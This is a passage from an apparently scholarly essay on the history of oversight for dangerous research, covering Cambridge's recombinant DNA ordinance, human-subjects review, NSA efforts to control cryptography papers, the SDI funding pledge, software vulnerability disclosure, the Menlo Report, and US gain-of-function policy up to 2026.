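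The process slowed research. The Economist's *One city's concern* counted seven months of delays. David Baltimore of MIT complained to his provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, also at Harvard, feared further delay, so he did some of his gene-cloning at Porton Down, a British centre for biological warfare research.

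### The companies arrive

Gilbert was also a founder of Biogen, a biotechnology company that began looking for an American laboratory in 1980. One of its investors warned against Cambridge because of the ordinance. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and a company executive found that officials in a nearby city without such rules were also uneasy. He wrote that Cambridge was preferable because "the battle" had already been fought there.

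The Cambridge council had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and by then the city's biohazards committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Biogen's enquiry revealed the repeal, and the company helped the city write a replacement. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but objected to a full permit review each year, because it did not want to spend millions on a building that the city might shut down. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the new ordinance passed 8 to 1 in 1981, with Vellucci against, and made companies share the cost of enforcement.

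Another new company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up. It then opened a laboratory in Boston after more angry hearings, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Greater Boston later became the world's densest centre of biotechnology, and by 2024 ninety of its communities had passed their own rules.

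### Did outside review earn trust?

Aidinoff and Kaiser treat Cambridge as a model. They argue that scientists can never win lasting public trust by policing themselves alone, and that the long public negotiation in Cambridge produced both trust and clear rules, which allowed research and industry to grow. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) similarly concludes that the strict ordinance unexpectedly made the city friendly to business and anchored the industry there.

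There is good evidence that clear rules were valuable. Biogen's internal papers show the company weighing a city with strict but settled rules against neighbours whose rules were uncertain, and the Genetics Institute's experience in Somerville shows what Biogen was worried about. But both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and California's biotechnology industry grew quickly under lighter rules. The ordinance probably influenced where in Greater Boston the companies settled more than whether the area would have a biotechnology industry.

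The evidence for trust is weaker. When Biogen applied in 1980, more than four years after Vellucci's first hearing, a former member of the review board said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". By then the rules she had helped write had no longer been in force for two years, apparently without anyone noticing. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, yet nobody came to oppose the company's expansion at that year's hearings.

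Money had a lot to do with the change. A 1980 state law limited taxes on residential property, so cities badly wanted commercial taxpayers, and Biogen promised jobs in a part of Cambridge that had stood empty for years. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci saying privately that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in the city.

Residents may have come to trust the process later. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) says that residents "feel protected by the process" and that recent disputes over laboratories have been about nuisances and housing. The department runs the process, so it is not neutral, but complaints about noise and parking are at least consistent with its claim.

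There is also a case for self-regulation. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) credit the NIH guidelines with four decades of success, which they attribute largely to the scientists' willingness to pause their work and talk to outsiders. Cambridge itself started from the scientists' rules and changed them only modestly. But the scientists could not supply legal authority over companies, or a decision by people who did not stand to gain from the research. Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument is stronger on the need for those two things than on trust.

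### Protecting the people in experiments

In 1974, Congress created another review system for research on human beings. From 1932 the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what disease they had, and did not give them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The study stopped only after newspapers exposed it in 1972.

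Congress responded to this and other abuses with the National Research Act. The Act set up a national commission and required institutions that did federally funded research on people to have it approved by an institutional review board (IRB). In 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. In practice, researchers must obtain informed consent.
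- Beneficence means avoiding harm and doing good where possible, so a board must weigh a study's risks against its benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers may not choose subjects just because they are poor or easy to control.

The Tuskegee study violated all three. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the institutional review board (IRB) system formalised practices that NIH's own research centres had already developed, so it is another documented case of borrowing.

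IRBs and biosafety committees are both local, both review proposals before the work starts, and both originally got their power from federal grants. NIH may well have had one in mind when it designed the other, but without other evidence, these similarities don't establish that. In 1976 the Senate was considering a bill to put recombinant DNA under a permanent commission on human subjects. NIH objected that a commission with such a broad mandate might not cope with so specialised a subject, and the two systems stayed separate.

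An IRB's power depends on whether a study has a "human subject". Federal regulations of 1981 defined one as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. The definition suits research in which a doctor gives someone a drug or takes a blood sample. It also fits the regulations' narrow view of risk, under which boards were not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produced.

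Human-subjects review is poorly suited to research on large collections of data. A researcher who downloads a million public photographs never meets the people in them, and may hold nothing that the regulations count as private. Under the regulations, someone who buys records with the names removed may have no human subjects, even if another researcher could identify the people. The harm may also come long after the data is collected, when a company or a police force uses a program trained on it, and it may fall on people who are not in the data. The Menlo Report of 2012 was an attempt to adapt the Belmont principles to computing research, but Aidinoff and Kaiser find that even the federal rules as updated in 2017 still do not deal effectively with this kind of work.

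## Computing meets prior review, pledges and disclosure rules, 1975–2014

In 1977, the year Cambridge passed its DNA ordinance, computing researchers had their own dispute with the government over dangerous results in cryptography, the making of codes. Governments had long done nearly all the serious work on codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects the government's own, did this work. But companies were starting to connect their computers and needed codes too.

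In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly over a tapped line without first agreeing on a key. In the usual form, each user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a second key secret for unlocking them. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon found a practical version, called RSA after their initials. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history, reports that the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified.

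### The warning letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing papers on cryptography might break US export rules, which counted cryptographic equipment as munitions. He wrote that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". He gave only his home address, but *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

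The letter still alarmed people. According to ACM (1994), a report from the main American computing society, the MIT group stopped distributing its paper while lawyers reviewed the matter. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he thought publication was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against having two of Hellman's students speak as planned, because a student would be harder to defend than a professor. On 10 October, Hellman presented their work while they stood on the stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

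Hellman had tried to avoid this fight by asking NSA staff which topics to stay away from, but they would not tell him. Unlike Szilard and Berg, who could judge for themselves which experiments were dangerous, a cryptographer outside the government could not tell which research was dangerous, because that depended on which codes the NSA was reading and which it was using.

The next incident involved an official order. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and in 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, forbade him to describe it to anyone but federal agents. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. Officials gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both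 orders within the year.

### Inman looks for a law

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA in the summer of 1977. He was puzzled at first, because the only non-government buyers of encryption he knew of were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that commercial computers would need protection and that the government would not provide it. Inman saw their point but still worried that foreign governments would adopt codes his agency could not break.

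Inman wanted powers like those the government held over "born secret" nuclear information. He tried to have a bill drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, a documented attempt to borrow the nuclear rule. The NSA's own history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. In a 1979 speech quoted in Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), Inman said that others feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little".

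Existing law did not help Inman much. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing their ideas. Inman disagreed. The lawyers did think that reviewing papers before publication might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. In December 1980 a House committee told Congress it had found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified", but warned that they might become so, by regulation or agreement, if Congress did nothing.

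The NSA also tried to control funding for cryptography research. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund such work, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic science, found no basis for the claim. In 1977 the NSF agreed to send relevant grant proposals to the NSA for comment. When Adleman applied for a grant in 1980, the NSA offered to fund the cryptographic part itself. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified.

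The NSF funded him instead, on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version. The biologists' rules had force because they were a condition of funding, but cryptographers had a choice of funders, and one funder was willing to resist the NSA.

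### The voluntary review

Inman could rely on neither the law nor the grants, so he asked for talks. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA proposed making it a crime to publish certain work without a licence. The group rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. The House committee had complained that they were taking the existence of "unnameable threats" on faith.

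In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA would say which topics concerned it, after consulting the professional societies.
2. An author with a paper on one of these topics could send it to the agency at the same time as to a journal.
3. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain them as far as it could.
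4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could then do as they liked.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge of working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a step towards a compulsory one.

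Foley counts 25 papers submitted for review by early 1982. Wallerstein, writing later that year, puts the total at about 46. The NSA thought two of these had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, still called the system a failure and repeated another writer's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That is hard to accept given Wallerstein's figures, since the whole field had only a few dozen people, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. But the review may have added little to what the agency already saw, because MIT routinely sent it new cryptography papers.

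The feared censorship did not happen either. ACM reports that a few authors withheld papers at the NSA's request and others made minor changes, but it finds no long-term chilling effect. The NSA even seems to have helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's inventions.

Accounts differ on when the review ended. Inman recalled that people used it for a decade and that it then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography grew rapidly. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect. Both may be right, since a voluntary procedure can formally remain in effect after researchers have forgotten it. The review suited a small field in which most people knew one another. It began too late to restrain the work that had worried the NSA most, because public-key cryptography and RSA were already in print.

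Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* placed the review in a sequence in which physicists lost their freedom from government control with Los Alamos, biologists lost theirs with the 1976 DNA rules, and now it was the mathematicians' turn. The closest precedent was Breit's wartime committee, but it is only a parallel. Breit had the advantages of a war and of being a physicist himself, while cryptographers were dealing in peacetime with an intelligence agency that had its own interest in the outcome.

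The government had more success controlling encryption products than research papers. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the attempt to control research "a dramatic failure" but find that export licences remained effective for years. American companies made more than half their computer sales abroad and disliked making two versions of a product, so the export limits also kept strong encryption out of products sold at home. The government relaxed the export rules substantially in January 2000.

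Both main opponents later had doubts. Inman found that foreign governments adopted the new codes more slowly than he had feared, and he came to worry more about poorly protected American companies. He said that if he could do it again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Hellman still thought he had been right that good encryption was needed, but he regretted how he had decided to fight. He recalled telling himself to forget what was right because he would never have more impact on society. He saw the danger in this reasoning only after watching a documentary about the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

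### Refusing missile-defence money

Physics influenced computing more directly through a pledge. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", a system of weapons, some in space, that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In the spring of 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a promise to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the wording preserved by the American Physical Society (APS). The pledge was addressed to all science and engineering faculty, and computer scientists could sign it.

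By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them most of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments.

Some computer scientists also wrote their own protests. At Berkeley, eight people signed *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). In 1986 the physicist Philip Anderson and the computer scientists John Backus and Ken Thompson were among the sponsors of a letter to Congress from scientists at industrial and government laboratories. This letter did not ask anyone to refuse money. Staff at such laboratories rarely chose who funded their work, so for some a pledge to do so would have meant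 promising to resign.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years, resigned in June 1985 from a panel on the computing that missile defence would need. He argued in eight short essays that programmers would have to write an enormous program without knowing what weapons and decoys it would face. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and it would have to work the first time, because a battle would last only minutes and leave no chance to fix mistakes. Parnas objected to taking money for a system that he believed nobody could ever trust, not to military work as such.

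The rest of the panel disagreed and reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into parts that could fight independently. Parnas replied that the parts would still have to work together, and that nobody could test their coordination either.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) took up the same arguments. It grew out of an electronic mailing list that researchers at Xerox started in 1981 because they feared a computer error could set off a nuclear war. CPSR gave computing a standing organisation for public argument, as the Federation of Atomic Scientists had done for physics. In the 1990s, it opposed government limits on encryption.

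The pledge probably had little effect on the research itself. Physics Today reported that the military was paying for a growing share of physics even as more physicists signed. Simon Worden, an official of the programme, said that very little of its research was basic and that few engineers had signed. Refusing the money could also hurt a researcher's chances of other Pentagon funding. Donald Hicks, then awaiting confirmation to a senior Pentagon post, told a Senate committee that he had little interest in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

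The pledge also did not quite match what most physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned a telephone survey of 549 physicists, in which 54 per cent called the programme a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. But 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work the signers had refused to do.

But the signers were also trying to persuade Congress and the public. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have turned down the money in silence. Their public pledge showed that the programme lacked the broad scientific support its officials had suggested. The government dropped the idea of a complete shield after the Cold War. The end of the Soviet threat and the enormous cost explain that decision better than the signatures do.

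### Disclosure with a deadline

Computing contributed its own way of handling software flaws. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It entered machines by guessing passwords and by exploiting flaws in common programs, including one that delivered mail. It often infected the same machine repeatedly, until the machine could run nothing else. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the network.

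Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed the worm and wrote repairs within days, but many sites had disconnected from the network and could not receive them. By the end of the month, the Pentagon's research agency had paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first centre where people could report flaws and learn how to fix them.

CERT passed each report privately to the software's maker and usually published nothing until the maker had a repair, known as a patch. Some administrators thought this put too little pressure on makers, who might leave a flaw unfixed for months while attackers who had found it broke into machines. In 1993 critics of this approach started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw, sometimes with a program that exploited it. Supporters of full disclosure argued that administrators could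 protect themselves only if they knew about a flaw, and that only embarrassment made companies hurry.

Companies answered that full disclosure helped attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves. The Code Red worm gave this argument some support. In July 2001 it infected more than 350,000 machines in a day through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

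The compromise was a fixed delay. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, the maker writes and tests a patch, and the two publish together. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder publishes anyway. CERT adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and in 2014 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days. People first called this practice "responsible disclosure". In 2010 Microsoft began promoting the name "coordinated disclosure", which did not imply that people who disclosed flaws differently were irresponsible.

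The deadline addresses two problems with Szilard's scheme, the open-ended silence and the risk of losing credit. Someone who finds a software flaw waits a few months at most, and the maker usually thanks them publicly. No central authority has to enforce the arrangement, because the maker knows that publication is coming, but it does depend on the maker not going to court. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained an order stopping three MIT students from giving a talk on flaws in its fare cards, although the conference had already handed out their slides. A judge lifted the order ten days later.

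### Why openness suits software

Publishing a flaw helps both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the flaw anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain most if a good remedy exists and can easily reach everyone.

Software usually does well on these tests. Flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so an attacker may well already know about the one a researcher is thinking of hiding. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely. The maker can then send it to every user over the internet or, if the flaw is in a website, fix it once for all visitors. Code Red exposed a weakness in the last step, since a patch protects only the machines that receive it. Automatic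 updates have since made that failure less common.

The balance changes when a remedy is slow or expensive. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key of an office building from one ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, so owners had to replace their locks or live with the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about viruses for which nobody can make a vaccine. By their reasoning, a 90-day deadline would not have helped the physicists of 1939, because no manufacturer could have used the time to remove the danger from uranium.

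### The Menlo Report

Disclosure rules covered what researchers did with a flaw once they had found it, but not what they did to other people's computers during the research. In 2009 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had secretly infected, and watched it for ten days. The team collected about 70 gigabytes of data that the criminals' software was stealing, including bank passwords. The work taught defenders a great deal, and the team passed its findings to banks and the police, but the computers' owners did not know it was happening.

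A university's review board might not have treated those owners as research subjects, because the experiment was on machines. The US Department of Homeland Security brought together computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists to deal with such cases, and published their conclusions as the Menlo Report in 2012. They took the three principles of the Belmont Report by name, which makes this one of the clearest documented borrowings in computing, and adapted each of them:

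- Respect for persons now extended to people whom a study affects through their computers or data, even if the researchers never deal with them. Where researchers cannot ask for consent, they should look for other ways to protect these people.
- Beneficence required researchers to look for harm to everyone with a stake in the system, including network operators and bystanders, and to plan how they would limit it if something went wrong.
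- Justice covered the choice of targets. Researchers should not study a group just because its machines are easy to break into.

The group also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and accept responsibility for the results. The addition made sense for network research because one experiment can cross many countries and break laws against computer intrusion without anyone intending harm. It also created a difficulty, because those laws are often vague and can forbid useful work. A companion document applied the principles to real and invented cases.

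The Menlo Report had much less force than its model, the Belmont Report, which came with federal rules and review boards that could stop a study. No regulation required anyone to follow the Menlo principles. Their main users became the committees that choose papers for security and network conferences, and several now direct authors to them. But these committees see a paper only after the experiment is over. In 2015 researchers submitted a paper to SIGCOMM, a leading network conference, on a tool that measured censorship by making web visitors' browsers request blocked sites without the visitors' knowledge. The researchers' universities' review boards had declined to examine the project because they did not consider it research on human subjects. The conference published the paper with a note at the top recording the committee's ethical concerns.

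## Gain-of-function research, from the 2001 mousepox paper to 2026

The SIGCOMM committee could judge the censorship study only after it was over, and biologists had faced the same problem in 2001. That year, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had altered the mousepox virus and that the new strain killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in the same way. The team had not set out to make a deadlier virus, so a review beforehand might well have missed the danger.

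The mousepox paper was published in full. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government was persuaded largely by the argument that publication would warn other groups who might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could result. People who disclose software flaws reason in much the same way, but they can usually expect the flaw to be patched.

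That autumn someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI later blamed a scientist at Fort Detrick, though its evidence is disputed. According to *Dual-use decision making*, these two events led policymakers to take an interest in dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm.

### Seven experiments of concern

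The journals acted first. In 2003 a group of editors agreed that they might alter or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, they also held that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. These principles conflict when the details needed to repeat the work are the ones that could cause harm.

A committee of the US National Academies, under the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink, looked at earlier stages of research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. They were experiments that would:

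- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs
- make a germ more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- make a germ spread more easily
- change the range of species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* explains that the committee wanted the existing biosafety and recombinant DNA committees to examine these for security risks as well. It did not want to ban any of them. This was a documented case of biology borrowing from its own earlier practice, and it was easy to arrange because the committees already existed. Their members knew about accidental infection but had little experience judging what an enemy might do with a result.

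The government also created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. It has up to 25 voting members, including microbiologists and specialists in law enforcement and publishing, and it can only advise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, count two rulings in its first decade. In 2005 the board quickly supported publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. In 2007 it proposed a system for universities to screen their own research, but the government did not issue a policy until 2014. When a harder case came up, the board was still reviewing papers after the research was done.

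### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

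The government asked the NSABB for advice. The board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusions without the methods. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it was worried mainly about misuse and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories. Officials would give the full details to researchers with a legitimate need for them. The Department of Health agreed and made the request public in December. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented, which is true of biology papers in journals but overlooks the physicists who withheld fission research from publication in 1940.

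On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments on how H5N1 might spread between mammals. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments consider the risks. The halt did not cover the two papers, which were already written.

In February, at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries supported full publication. The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. He objected but applied. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin 2020), one of several AI papers to cite the case, mentions that he later received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment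 aside two years later.

Meanwhile both teams had revised their papers and supplied more data. On 30 March the NSABB reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The board had concluded that the viruses were less dangerous than they first appeared. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said another reason was that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

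American policy left the NSABB little room. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either classifies the results of basic research or leaves them unrestricted. The board had proposed something in between, but no system existed to carry it out.

### The flu dispute beside 1939 and 1974

When the board explained its advice in early 2012, it compared the moment to Asilomar and to the position of physicists in the 1940s. These comparisons are evidence that the earlier cases inspired the board, but the arrangements differed in most respects.

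| | Fission, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists were to hold back | Measurements of neutrons | Two types of experiment | First the methods in two papers, then a type of experiment |
| Who asked | Szilard and a few other émigrés | The field's leading researchers, with the National Academy's backing | A government board, then the researchers themselves |
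| When | After several laboratories had the idea | Before most of the experiments | After both teams had finished |
| End date | None | A conference within months | 60 days, which became a year |
| Who could defeat it | Any one laboratory | A laboratory that broke ranks, though only in part | For the papers, anyone who leaked them; for the pause, much as in 1974 |
| Outcome | Joliot refused and the plan collapsed | No known breach | The journals printed everything; the pause held |

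In 2012, secrecy failed but the moratorium held, even though both were tried in the same field, in the same months and largely by the same people. A single leak would have completely undone the redaction, and reviewers, editors and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts. The moratorium, like the one in 1974, could have continued even if someone had broken it.

Gregory Breit's wartime committee could restrict papers because it mailed them to a small circle of physicists in one country. The people with the best claim to the flu data included health officials in the Asian countries where the virus was killing poultry and sometimes farmers. Some of these countries had supplied virus samples to the rest of the world and resented how little they got back. Even if an agency had agreed to keep a list of approved readers drawn up in Washington, the list would have been hard to defend in those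 countries.

The timing was also worse than in the 1970s, when Robert Pollack could object to the experiment in Berg's laboratory while it was still a plan. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) adds that Pollack and a colleague drafted a warning letter to *Science* and *Nature* in 1971 but never sent it. Nobody outside the two flu teams had a similar chance to object, at least in public, before the Malta conference.

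In December 2012 *Nature* printed "Self-censorship is not enough", a comment by the historian David Kaiser and the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno. They drew on the nuclear and recombinant DNA cases to argue that scientists' own restraint cannot control dangerous research unless it is backed by formal oversight that includes people from outside the field. The flu papers support their main point. Fouchier and Kawaoka showed restraint only after they had their results, and they and their colleagues decided for themselves when to end it. But the nuclear case also shows a risk of formal oversight, because the system that replaced the physicists' self-censorship classified far more than Szilard had wanted to hide.

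The flu researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013, after just over a year. They told colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules to keep waiting, which mainly affected those with US funding. The US government issued its rules a month later, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. From then on, the health department would review proposals for this kind of H5N1 work before funding them.

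### The funders take over

In the summer of 2014, the CDC admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they showed that even the agency that writes the biosafety manual made serious mistakes. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe that the debate had by then moved from biosecurity, the fear of misuse, to biosafety, the fear of accidents. Stopping an experiment addresses both risks, while withholding its methods section does nothing to prevent accidents.

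On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing such studies to pause voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later let at least ten continue. Baskin and colleagues list this pause among the events that seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they reject that conclusion because of the record of the recombinant DNA guidelines. The comparison favours the 1970s because biologists called for the 1974 pause themselves, whereas many virologists learned of the 2014 pause from a letter about their grant.

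The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework in its place. It worked as follows:

1. NIH or another agency in the department identified a proposal that it wanted to fund and that seemed likely to create a more dangerous version of a germ capable of causing a pandemic.
2. A committee from across the department judged whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.
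3. The agency took the committee's advice into account and decided.

By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. This may be partly because such experiments are rare, but the framework's design also kept the number low. Its definition excluded surveillance and vaccine development, and the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, without referring it, because its staff judged that the work fell outside the definition. The government did not announce the first approvals, and the public learned of them from a journalist in 2019.

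### The 2024 policy and the order of May 2025

Covid-19 made the question political. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals, but either possibility made three reviews in four years seem too few. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that covered more germs and more experiments, so universities would have to screen more of their own proposals. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), marking it down because the public would not get detailed information about the research under review.

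In January 2025, NIH published instructions for carrying out the policy (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop fairly safe studies.

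The order affected laboratories immediately. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the other paused work, on antibodies, did not directly involve a pathogen. The new policy missed its September 2025 deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on drafts and wanted strict limits, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". For more than a year, American virologists worked under a suspension defined too vaguely for them to tell whether it applied to them.

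### A prohibition in July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that would produce any of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are closely based on the Fink committee's list and worded almost the same as in a 2012 government policy. The 2012 policy used them only to decide which research on 15 named germs and toxins needed review, while the 2026 policy uses them to ban funding for research on any biological agent.

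The ban is less absolute than it looks. A footnote allows for weighing the benefit of new medicines against the harm, so a judgement about risk and benefit comes in through the definition. The policy also creates a second category, "potential" dangerous research, which may go ahead after review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits, and plan how to keep the work from crossing into the banned category.
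3. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It reports publicly each year and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless.
4. The funding agency decides, and the institution's committee checks approved work at least once a year.
5. If the experiment unexpectedly enters the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

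Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution for false certification. No earlier policy in this field had penalties like these. The policy allows but does not require institutions to include a local community member on their committees, which is less than Cambridge required in 1977.

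The government's power still comes from its funding, as it did under the first recombinant DNA guidelines. A university with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind each year. A company without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and according to the policy, stopping everyone would take a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. A federal group is to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

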